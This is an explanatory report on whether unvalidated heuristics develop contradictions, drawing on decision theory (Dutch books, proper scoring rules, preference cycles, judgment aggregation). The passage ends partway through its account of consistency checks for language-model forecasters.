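# Whether Unvalidated Learned Heuristics Become Internally Inconsistent, and How to Test for It

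## What it means for a learned rule to be unvalidated or inconsistent

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses only part of the available information. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) gives the example of a shopper who guesses the bill from how full the cart looks. People learn many such rules from experience or teaching, and institutions and trained machines acquire theirs in comparable ways. They then use the rules in new settings, often without checking that the rules still work. Researchers in psychology, statistics and machine learning study whether rules learned this way come to contradict one another, and how to test for it.

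Contrary to the older view, a heuristic that ignores information does not necessarily make more errors than a full calculation, because full calculation rests on assumptions that often fail. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) therefore argue in *Heuristic decision making* that how well a heuristic performs in an uncertain world must be tested case by case. Problems arise when nobody tests the heuristic or when the test is misleading.

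### The physician who was always right

The medical author Lewis Thomas told the best-known story of this kind in 1983. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for recognising typhoid fever in its first stages. He believed that the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before giving a diagnosis, and his predictions of typhoid always came true. He did not wash his hands between patients (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). Thomas judged him a more effective carrier than Mary Mallon, the cook nicknamed Typhoid Mary, who infected people in New York while showing no symptoms herself (Nautilus, *The Strange Case of Typhoid Mary*, 2016).

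The physician's heuristic was to judge typhoid by the tongue. The cases he learned it from were his learning setting, and the patients he used it on were his target setting. Validating a heuristic means comparing its answers with what is true or works in the target setting, and correcting it accordingly.

The physician's predictions matched his patients' outcomes, but this did not validate his rule. His examinations caused those outcomes, so the comparison could hardly have shown him wrong. To test the rule, he needed to judge some patients by eye without touching them, or wash his hands between patients.

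A statistical model can predict accurately while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side-effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth. Doctors then give radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would have gained most. They die sooner, and the model's predictions look as accurate as before.

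Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two groups are the same size and that 60% of slow-tumour patients and 40% of fast-tumour patients survive six months when everyone gets radiotherapy. Suppose also that only 15% of fast-tumour patients survive that long without it. The new policy then widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 45. The AUC (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. Under the new policy the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.74, while 25 of every 100 fast-tumour patients die within six months who would have lived longer with radiotherapy.

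van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both, in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. If doctors treat the patients with the better prognosis, and the treatment helps both groups, the model is self-fulfilling. Whether it also does harm depends on the old policy. Where doctors used to treat everyone, some patients lose a treatment that worked; where they used to treat no one, some patients gain one, and the AUC rises just the same. The AUC by itself therefore cannot tell a good deployment from a bad one.

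Conversely, if a model flags people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors then treat them successfully, its forecasts will look worse afterwards because the treatment prevented heart attacks it predicted. If a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after doctors start using it, the model was no use for their decisions, because outcomes didn't change. This is why the definition of validation includes "or works".

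### Two settings and six ways they can relate

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the information in a learning setting, L, with the information in a target setting, T. It does not make the usual textbook assumption that a sample and the cases to be predicted are random draws from one population. Its running example is a personnel manager who has used a test to select staff in the past and now uses it on new applicants. The table gives the paper's six cases.

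| Relation between L and T | The manager's situation | Type of environment |
|---|---|---|
| A. L and T match exactly | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | Kind |
| B. L and T match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| C. L is only a part of T | Nobody knows how applicants scoring below 10 would perform, because the firm never hired any | Wicked |
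| D. T is only a part of L | The local university has lowered its admission standards and the strongest candidates no longer apply, which the manager does not realise | Wicked |
| E. L and T overlap, and differ for systematic reasons | The people hired had excellent mentors, who raised their performance | Wicked |
| F. L and T have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no relation to performance | Wicked |

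The physician belongs in case E, along with self-fulfilling prophecies generally, because his own actions biased the sample he learned from. People can also end up in a wicked environment without causing it. For example, someone whose employer asks them to predict beyond the range of past data is in case C.

Kindness comes in degrees, and it is not the same as predictability. With enough noise, a manager in case B may predict worse than one in case C. The mismatch in B is random, so it tends to average out over many cases. In C it is systematic, and another thousand employees who all scored above 10 will teach the manager nothing about applicants who score 5.

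Hogarth and colleagues suggest that people don't notice when the two settings differ because they usually assume that the settings match. That assumption is the easiest to make, and an inference often only has to be roughly right. Even when a manager knows that cases are missing, it is unclear how to correct for them.

### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth introduced the words "kind" and "wicked" in 2001 to describe feedback. In a kind environment, people get accurate and timely feedback on their judgments. In a wicked one, the feedback is missing or misleading, and people can grow confident in inaccurate answers. The idea goes back to 1978 work by Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn on how people's own actions distort what they can learn. An employer who rejects an applicant never finds out how the applicant would have done. Hogarth also gives the example of smiling at an acquaintance who smiles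 back. You conclude that the acquaintance likes you, but they might not have smiled if you hadn't smiled first.

*Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) extends the distinction to agents built on language models, with the example of a user who abruptly leaves a session. The user may be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided, and the exit looks the same in each case.

The 2015 framework defines kind and wicked environments by how well the setting where a rule is learned matches the setting where it is used, rather than by the quality of feedback. In case D, the manager's feedback on past applicants may have been flawless, and the rule may have passed every check anyone made at the time, but then the applicants changed. The manager learned in a kind environment under the feedback definition but a wicked one under the matching definition. The matching definition is more useful for the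 question of unvalidated rules because it makes clear that a rule validated thoroughly in one setting can be wholly unvalidated in another.

A wicked environment also differs from a merely unpredictable one, because it can contain strong regularities. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. Experienced fire commanders and neonatal nurses have both, at least for much of their work. Stock traders lack the cues, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. Long-term political forecasting looks similar, since the experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. In the typhoid ward, by contrast, there was a very strong regularity, and the physician learned it but misread its cause.

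### Wrong, unstable, inconsistent

So far, this report has compared each rule with the world separately. Contradiction is a relation between answers, and it is easy to confuse with two other faults. The example used here is a magistrate who decides which defendants to release on bail before trial.

Suppose the magistrate releases everyone who has a job, but in this district having a job makes no difference to whether people turn up for trial. The rule lacks accuracy, which is agreement between its answers and the facts. If the magistrate reads the same file on Monday and Thursday and releases the defendant only on Monday, the problem is instability, which means giving different answers to the same question on different occasions.

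Answers to two or more related questions are inconsistent when they cannot all be right. Suppose a magistrate says the court should release defendants who have never missed a hearing and hold defendants charged with a violent offence. Those answers conflict when a defendant who has never missed a hearing is charged with assault. One can see this conflict without knowing which answer is wrong, or anything else about bail. When the answers are probabilities, inconsistency is usually called incoherence. An example is putting a defendant's chance of appearing at 70% and the same defendant's chance of failing to appear at 50%.

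The contradiction in the bail example may go unnoticed for years if no defendant meets both descriptions. It also depends on the rules being strict. If the magistrate had said only that courts should *usually* release the one group and *usually* hold the other, both statements could be true, and a defendant who met both descriptions would be a hard case rather than a contradiction.

Kahneman and Klein use "inconsistency" to mean instability in the sense given here. Their main evidence is a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients, 861 in all, were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments, estimating how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. He then compared each model with its clinician on new cases, and the model was almost always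 more accurate. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that a model applies the clinician's weights the same way every time, while the clinician does not. Instability can therefore reduce accuracy considerably. The study does not show whether any clinician held two rules that contradicted each other.

Work on these faults often uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

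Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A magistrate who would rather release Adams than Brown, Brown than Clark, and Clark than Adams violates it. No ranking of the three defendants fits all three preferences.

The physician did well by these standards. In the story, he applied one rule the same way each time, so his forecasts were stable and he had no second rule that could contradict the first. If he put the chance of typhoid at 100% each time he predicted it, his Brier score on those forecasts was zero, the best possible. (The story doesn't cover the patients he declared healthy.) Yet he was wrong about what the tongue revealed, and people fell ill because of it. A test that looked only for contradictions among his forecasts would have missed this error.

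Consistency is always relative to a set of questions, and the doctor's forecasts alone were too narrow a set. A wider test might have exposed a conflict in his beliefs. If asked whether unwashed hands can carry typhoid from one patient to another, a hospital doctor of the period might well have said yes, which is hard to reconcile with treating each new case as proof of a diagnostic gift. People are also poor at noticing this problem in their own judgments. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on the internal consistency of the information behind a judgment rather than its quality, so people can feel sure of a conclusion when the evidence is flimsy but all points one way.

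### Three separate questions

The suspicion that unvalidated heuristics become inconsistent bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

One question is whether contradictions arise at all. A single pair of answers that cannot both be right is enough to show that they do for a given person, institution or machine, but it doesn't show how common such pairs are or whether they ever affect a decision.

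Another question is whether contradictions accumulate as rules are added. Each new rule could conflict with any existing rule, so adding rules creates more opportunities for contradiction. But a new rule may cover cases that no older rule touches, or its author may have written it to remove an existing conflict. Answering the question requires following one system as it grows, or comparing systems that differ in size and little else.

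The hardest question is whether lack of validation causes the inconsistency. Finding contradictions in an unvalidated set of rules does not show this, since a validated set might contain just as many. Testing it requires comparing learners who get feedback from the target setting with otherwise similar learners who do not. There is some reason to expect a difference, because two contradictory answers cannot both agree with the facts, and a theorem links certain kinds of feedback to coherence. But real validation is usually partial. If the magistrate corrects the rule about missed hearings after seeing who turned up for trial, but never checks the rule about violent offences, the correction may remove a conflict between the two rules or create a new one.

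## Formal arguments for and against expecting contradictions

### A false story can be consistent

A set of rules can be consistent even if nobody has checked it. The typhoid physician, for example, was wrong about what the tongue showed, but his forecasts did not conflict with one another.

Each way a set of statements could turn out can be written as a row of 1s for the true statements and 0s for the false ones. Bruno de Finetti showed that a forecast, which gives each statement a probability, is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of such rows. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves this again. Someone who is certain of one story puts all the weight on one row, so their forecast is coherent even if the story is false.

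Learning from people who disagree with each other does not have to produce incoherence either, because an average of coherent forecasts is always coherent. Suppose one adviser puts a defendant's chance of appearing in court at 90% and another puts it at 20%. A magistrate who averages their forecasts gets 55% for appearing and 45% for failing to appear, which sum to 100%.

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) similarly argues that a system can satisfy every standard axiom of rational choice while having terrible beliefs and goals. Anyone who expects unvalidated rules to contradict each other therefore needs a reason beyond the lack of validation.

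### How feedback penalises incoherence

One reason to expect contradictions is that feedback tends to remove incoherence, so rules that get no feedback may stay incoherent. For example, a magistrate might give a defendant a 60% chance of appearing and also a 60% chance of failing to appear.

De Finetti tied beliefs to bets. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 60% should be willing to buy or sell for 60 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The magistrate would therefore pay $1.20 in total for one ticket on each claim. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so the magistrate loses 20 cents whatever the defendant does. A set of bets that someone would accept individually at their stated odds, but that together are certain to lose them money, is called a Dutch book. If the magistrate had said 40% for both claims, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets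 from the magistrate for 80 cents and collected $1.

The Dutch book theorem generalises the example: if someone's odds violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees them a loss. The axioms require that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that anything certain has probability 1, and that the probability of either of two incompatible events happening is the sum of their probabilities. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that if the odds obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that both results depend on how one defines a bet and a sure loss.

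A penalty for inaccuracy has the same effect without a bookmaker. The table gives the squared errors for three forecasts, summed over the two questions.

| Chance of appearing, chance of failing to appear | Penalty if the defendant appears | Penalty if the defendant fails to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
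| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Forecasting 0.5 for both an event and its negation earns a lower penalty than forecasting 0.6 for both, whatever happens, so the first forecast dominates the second. Predd and colleagues proved that every incoherent forecast about a finite list of events is dominated by a coherent one, and that no coherent forecast is dominated by any other. Their theorem covers the Brier score and every other continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

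In the proof, each forecast about the defendant is a point in a square. The coherent forecasts lie on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends are the two possible outcomes. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off this diagonal. Moving it to the nearest point on the diagonal, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both ends, so the squared error falls whichever outcome occurs.

The theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast is better, but not that every way of restoring coherence helps. A magistrate who keeps the probability of appearing at 0.6 and cuts the probability of staying away to 0.4 does worse than before if the defendant stays away. Only coherent forecasts that put the probability of appearing between about 0.49 and 0.51 beat the original whether or not the defendant appears.

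The theorem also compares forecasts without describing how anyone learns to make them. Suppose the magistrate sees many similar cases, gets a Brier score on both questions each time, and adjusts the two numbers to lower the average penalty. If 80% of these defendants appear, the best numbers are the observed frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2, which must add up to 1 because each defendant either appears or doesn't. Adjusting the numbers only for accuracy therefore makes them coherent too. Andrews cites a case in which training a language model on the outcomes of its forecasts made the forecasts more consistent, although nobody had targeted consistency.

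Feedback has this effect only on the questions it covers. Suppose a clerk scores the magistrate's answers about who will appear but never those about who will fail to appear. The first number rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the second stays at 0.6. The magistrate is now more accurate, but the two numbers add up to 1.4 instead of 1.2, and the sure loss on the two bets has doubled to 40 cents.

Few people would miss a conflict between a statement and its direct opposite. A conflict is easier to miss when the link between two questions is less obvious, such as when one rule estimates risk from a defendant's job and another estimates it from the charge. But feedback can only explain why contradictions disappear or persist, not how they arise.

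### Cues that combine into a cycle

Contradictions can arise when someone combines several rules, even if each rule is consistent. Suppose a magistrate ranks three defendants by three cues.

| Cue | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at past hearings | Adams | Brown | Clark |
| Steady employment | Brown | Clark | Adams |
| Mildness of the charge | Clark | Adams | Brown |

When comparing two defendants, the magistrate prefers to release whoever does better on at least two cues. Adams beats Brown on attendance and charge. Brown beats Clark on attendance and employment. Clark beats Adams on employment and charge. These preferences violate transitivity, although each cue on its own ranks the three defendants consistently.

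The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785 for voters choosing among candidates. Gustafsson notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that Kenneth May gave a version with one chooser and three criteria in 1954.

The pattern arises only when the cues disagree in a particular way. Three cues can rank three defendants in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a cycle. If the cues ranked people at random, a cycle would occur in about 6% of cases. Real cues often agree, which makes cycles rarer. Adding more defendants creates more chances for a cycle.

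The cycle also depends on how the magistrate combines the cues. Someone who gives points for each cue and adds them up can't produce a cycle, because the totals always rank the defendants, possibly with ties. Someone who always follows the most important cue and uses the others only to break ties can't produce one either. So learning several rules from different places creates cycles only if the method of combining them allows it.

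Some people might use whichever cue comes to mind instead of combining them. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, study a chooser who picks one ranking at random for each comparison. With the three cues above, each comparison has a two-thirds chance of going the way the cycle requires. All three go that way with probability 8/27, and all three go the opposite way, which is also a cycle, with probability 1/27. The chance of a cycle is therefore one third, and Rubinstein and Segal prove that no other mix of rankings of three options gives a higher chance.

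If a chooser takes a fresh sample of each option's value for every comparison, the chance of a cycle is at most 8/27 with three options, but it can approach 1 as the number of options grows. Finding few cycles in a short test is therefore weak evidence that a chooser has a stable ranking.

A cycle of this random kind may vanish if a tester repeats the three questions, because the answers may change. The magistrate who always counts cues will give the same cycle every time, so a test has to repeat its questions to distinguish the two kinds of cycle.

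### A court that contradicts itself

Groups can run into a similar problem with yes-or-no judgments. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
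|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The court can avoid it by voting only on the contract and the breach and deducing liability from the results, which makes the defendant liable. It can also avoid it by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant is not liable.

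List and Pettit prove that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They consider any method of turning individual judgments into group judgments that meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It treats all members equally.
- It decides each question only from the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

If the questions include two separate claims and whether both are true, no such method always gives the group a complete, consistent set of answers that includes everything they imply.

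A group can avoid contradictions by giving up one of the requirements. It can let one member decide, or decide some questions first and deduce the answers to the rest. It can also accept a claim only when a large enough majority supports it, and leave other questions open. With *k* questions, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees that the accepted claims are consistent. That means more than two thirds for 3 questions and more than 99% for 100. The three judges above would have to be unanimous, and they disagree on every question, so the court would decide nothing.

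The paradox can build up over time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on whether to cut other spending. The party could follow the majority in each vote and still end up with an inconsistent programme, even if no member changed their mind.

This can happen even when the judges or party members receive feedback, but only if they disagree. If good feedback led all three judges to the right answers about the contract and the breach, they would agree, and the paradox could not arise. Validation can therefore prevent some contradictions by removing disagreement, even if nobody looks for them.

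A single learner can also learn a contradiction from teachers who disagree, despite the earlier point about averages. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, describes a language model that learns from two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Suppose the first wrote 80% of the formal texts and the second wrote 80% of the casual ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will assign the claim probability 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual. If the model traded at these probabilities, someone could use casual language to buy a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then use formal language to sell it back for 80 cents, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

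Style is evidence about which author is writing, so one might object that the model is right to use it. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. The cue therefore fails in the target setting, even though it worked in the learning setting. More text from the same two authors would not help, because the model has already learned the pattern perfectly.

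### Counting pairs of rules

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. A set of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 rules make 45 pairs and 100 rules make 4,950. If each pair independently has a 0.1% chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.999^45, or about 4%, for 10 rules and 1 − 0.999^4950, or about 99%, for 100 rules.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose that 99% of rule books come from a careful drafter and contain no conflicts, while the other 1% come from two committees that never spoke to each other, and each pair of rules in those books has a 10% chance of conflict. A pair picked from a random rule book still has a 0.1% chance of conflict, but the chance that a book of 100 rules contains any conflict is now about 1%, compared with 99% under independence. The average number of conflicts per book is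 about five in both cases, because averages do not depend on independence, but in the second case all the conflicts are in 1% of the books.

The argument also assumes that the chance of conflict per pair stays the same as the rule book grows. Two rules can conflict only if some case falls under both, and large rule books often divide their subject into separate topics. Suppose 100 rules cover 10 topics, with 10 rules each and no overlap between topics. Only 450 pairs can conflict. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict is 36%. If every new topic brought its own 10 rules, the expected number of conflicts would grow only in proportion to the number of rules.

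However, counting pairs misses conflicts that involve three or more rules. Any two of the court's three verdicts are compatible under the law, but all three together are contradictory. A set of 100 rules contains 161,700 groups of three, and searching for larger conflicts soon becomes impractical. Dragonevskiy notes that checking groups of claims up to a fixed size is manageable, but checking whether a whole set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the set grows.

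The pair count also doesn't show that lack of validation causes the contradictions. Suppose validation made conflicts ten times rarer, at 0.01% per pair. A rule book with 100 validated rules would still have a 39% chance of containing at least one conflict. Validated and unvalidated rule books would then both often contain contradictions, so a fair comparison would have to count them instead of checking whether any exist.

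### Whether exploitation would remove contradictions

Contradictions might also disappear because they are costly. Gustafsson retells an example from 1955 in which a dean offers a new professor three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige is worth giving up $500. But the professor also prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 is worth more than the prestige. Starting from A, the professor swaps to C, then to B, then back to A, paying the dean $20 each time. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Philosophers call this a money pump and use it to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

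The professor could avoid the $60 loss by thinking ahead. Suppose the professor knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. After accepting B, the professor would pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending up with A and $60 less. The professor prefers to stop at C, and gets it for $20. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this objection with a different sequence of offers, which exploits cyclic preferences even in people who think ahead. Unlike an older pump of this type, theirs does not assume that people who have made an irrational choice would still trust themselves to act rationally later.

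Some writers on AI safety draw a much broader conclusion from arguments like these. They claim that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses as though it had given every outcome a number and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average. These writers infer that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because such systems will not make these mistakes.

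Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that agents are exploitable unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent can be represented this way if and only if its preferences meet four axioms. It does not show that violating the axioms makes an agent exploitable. The Dutch book theorem does involve sure losses, but it restricts only beliefs, not preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to connect preferences to exploitation, but they need further assumptions.

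Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. They may prefer neither, even when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

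Someone with a gap might swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which leaves them a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests preventing this kind of exploitation with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you previously turned down. The person can still take the album, but will then refuse to swap it for the egg alone. The policy never requires them to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know what offers are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also rejects the claim that rationality requires coherence, and cites a 2023 paper by Petersen that formalizes a choice rule of this type.

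This is a good reply to the claim that exploitation forces agents to have complete preferences. It helps less with cyclic preferences, because the policy assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Someone with cyclic preferences has made judgments that conflict, rather than leaving a comparison unsettled as someone with a preferential gap does.

The difference is easy to miss in a test that forces people to choose. Someone who cannot compare an egg with an album, even when a dollar is added to the egg, might arbitrarily pick the egg over the album, and later the album over the egg plus a dollar. They also prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so their answers form a cycle if recorded as preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than rational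 in this way. A test for contradictions should therefore let people say that they have no preference.

A more practical objection is that there may be nobody to exploit the inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent person may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can refuse to bet if they do. A bookmaker who took the other side of each bet would hand them a sure gain. Some philosophers treat the sure loss as a sign of a logical fault instead of a practical danger. Frank Ramsey, who first suggested the argument, and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. Even if they are right that incoherence is a fault, that is no reason to expect it to go away.

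Exploitation can correct a rule only if someone notices the contradiction and profits from it, and the person using the rule can trace their loss to the contradiction. This is plausible for a bookmaker who posts odds in public, since gamblers look for such mistakes. It is much less plausible for a magistrate, who loses nothing when contradictory decisions affect different defendants.

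## How a consistency check is built and scored

A contradiction that has no consequences for the person or system holding it can last until someone looks for it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method for finding such contradictions. The method is meant for models whose answers people cannot grade, such as chess programs that play better than any human, but it works just as well on a magistrate's decisions.

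### The general form

To run a consistency check, a tester asks related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. Fluri and colleagues write each check as a rule of the form "if P, then Q", where P is a relation among the questions and Q is a relation that must then hold among the true answers. If the questions satisfy P but someone's answers violate Q, at least one of the answers is wrong.

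One of their examples concerns the 2026 football World Cup. Argentina could not win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance of winning had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group. If the forecaster gave it a 50% chance of winning but only a 40% chance of surviving the group, a tester could see before the tournament began that there was a mistake. The tester could not tell whether the chance of winning was too high, the chance of surviving too low, or both.

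When the answers are probabilities, a single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 40% was wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires Q to hold for every possible outcome of the events, and also for any forecast that correctly reflects how uncertain they are.

Passing a thousand checks does not prove consistency, because the next pair of questions may produce a violation.

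### An idea from software testing

Programmers faced the same problem decades earlier. A tester normally compares a program's output with the correct output, but sometimes nobody knows the correct output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. A tester can easily confirm that the route exists but would find it hard to confirm that it is the shortest.

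If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from X to Y must equal the shortest distance from Y to X. If the shortest route passes through V, the distances from X to V and from V to Y must add up to the total. The tester can run the route-finding program on these other pairs of points and compare the results. Chen and colleagues called this metamorphic testing because new tests evolve from old ones.

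A recommended way to build a consistency check is to start from tests that the program seems to pass. In one example, a program looks up a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It repeatedly halves the list, but a fault makes it skip the entry just after the midpoint. A search for 25 correctly returns position 6, so that test doesn't reveal the fault. Searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, reveal it because they find nothing, even though both numbers are in the list.

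### Relations between answers

Paleka and colleagues use ten relations between probabilities. The table lists the main ones, along with one from Fluri and colleagues that relates quantities. The example violations are invented.

| Relation | What the answers must satisfy | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | If A and B mean the same, Pr(A) = Pr(B) | 70% that the defendant "will appear in court", 60% that the defendant "will attend the hearing" |
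| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | 60% for appearing, 60% for failing to appear |
| Implication | If A implies B, Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) | 50% for winning the World Cup, 40% for surviving the group stage |
| Conjunction | Pr(A and B) is at most the smaller of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and at least Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1 | 80% for appearing, 70% for avoiding rearrest, 40% for both |
| Conditional probability | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | 80% for appearing, 50% for conviction after appearing, 60% for both |
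| Monotonicity | Forecasts of a total that can only grow must not fall over time | 12,000 people will have climbed Everest by 2032, and 11,000 by 2036 |

Some of these checks are much easier to pass than others. Random answers between 0 and 1 would pass an implication check half the time and a conjunction check one time in six, but would almost never satisfy an equation such as the one for negation.

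A forecaster can also pass by being uninformative. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% passes the paraphrase and negation checks. It also passes the implication and conjunction checks, but it fails the conditional probability check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the forecaster gives 0.5 for the joint probability. A tester therefore needs to check several kinds of relation.

### From a relation to a test

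After choosing a relation, testers need sets of questions linked by it. Paleka and colleagues collected questions from forecasting websites, generated others from news articles, and used a language model to turn them into linked sets. Random combinations produce odd questions, such as how much SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%, so they ranked 2,000 combinations by relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. They then used a language model to verify the links, rejecting, for example, a "negation" whose detailed conditions did not match those of the original question.

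Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid most of this work by building all their questions from one list of outcomes. They divide a stock's next-day return into four ranges and ask about every combination of ranges except none and all four, which makes 14 events. The links follow from how they built the events.

The tester then asks each question separately. A magistrate who has just put the chance of appearing at 60% can find the chance of not appearing by subtraction, so asking both together mostly tests arithmetic. Andrews and Sarkar put every question to the model in a fresh session, with no access to the other answers. When they instead asked one model about all 14 events at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Everything apart from the question should stay the same between sessions. Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of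 questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

Repeating the questions separates inconsistency from instability. Suppose a magistrate puts a defendant's chance of appearing at 70% on Monday and 50% on Thursday, and the chance of failing to appear at 40% on both days. The totals are 110% and 90%, so each day's answers are incoherent. But the averages, 60% and 40%, are coherent, so the problem is instability. If the total were 110% on both days, averaging would not remove the contradiction. Fluri and colleagues ran this kind of control by asking a language model the same question four times. Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations in their paraphrase check.

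Finally, the tester can search for worse cases. Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly altered chess positions to make a program's evaluations disagree more, and it found up to 40 times as many failures as random sampling did. For a model that judges human rights cases, they looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most heavily, then paraphrased that fact. Such searches help testers find out whether contradictions exist and how bad they get. But the failure rate in a search is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, so the tester needs a random sample of ordinary questions to estimate that rate.

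### Scoring incoherent probabilities

Few forecasters give probabilities that add up to exactly 1, so testers measure how large a violation is. Fluri and colleagues use a different measure for each relation. For negation, they take the gap between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, and count a gap above 0.2 as a strong violation. For monotonicity, they use (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the years. ρ is 1 when the forecasts rise every year and −1 when they fall every year. If two neighbouring forecasts out of five are in the wrong order, the score is 0.05, whether they differ by one climber or ten thousand.

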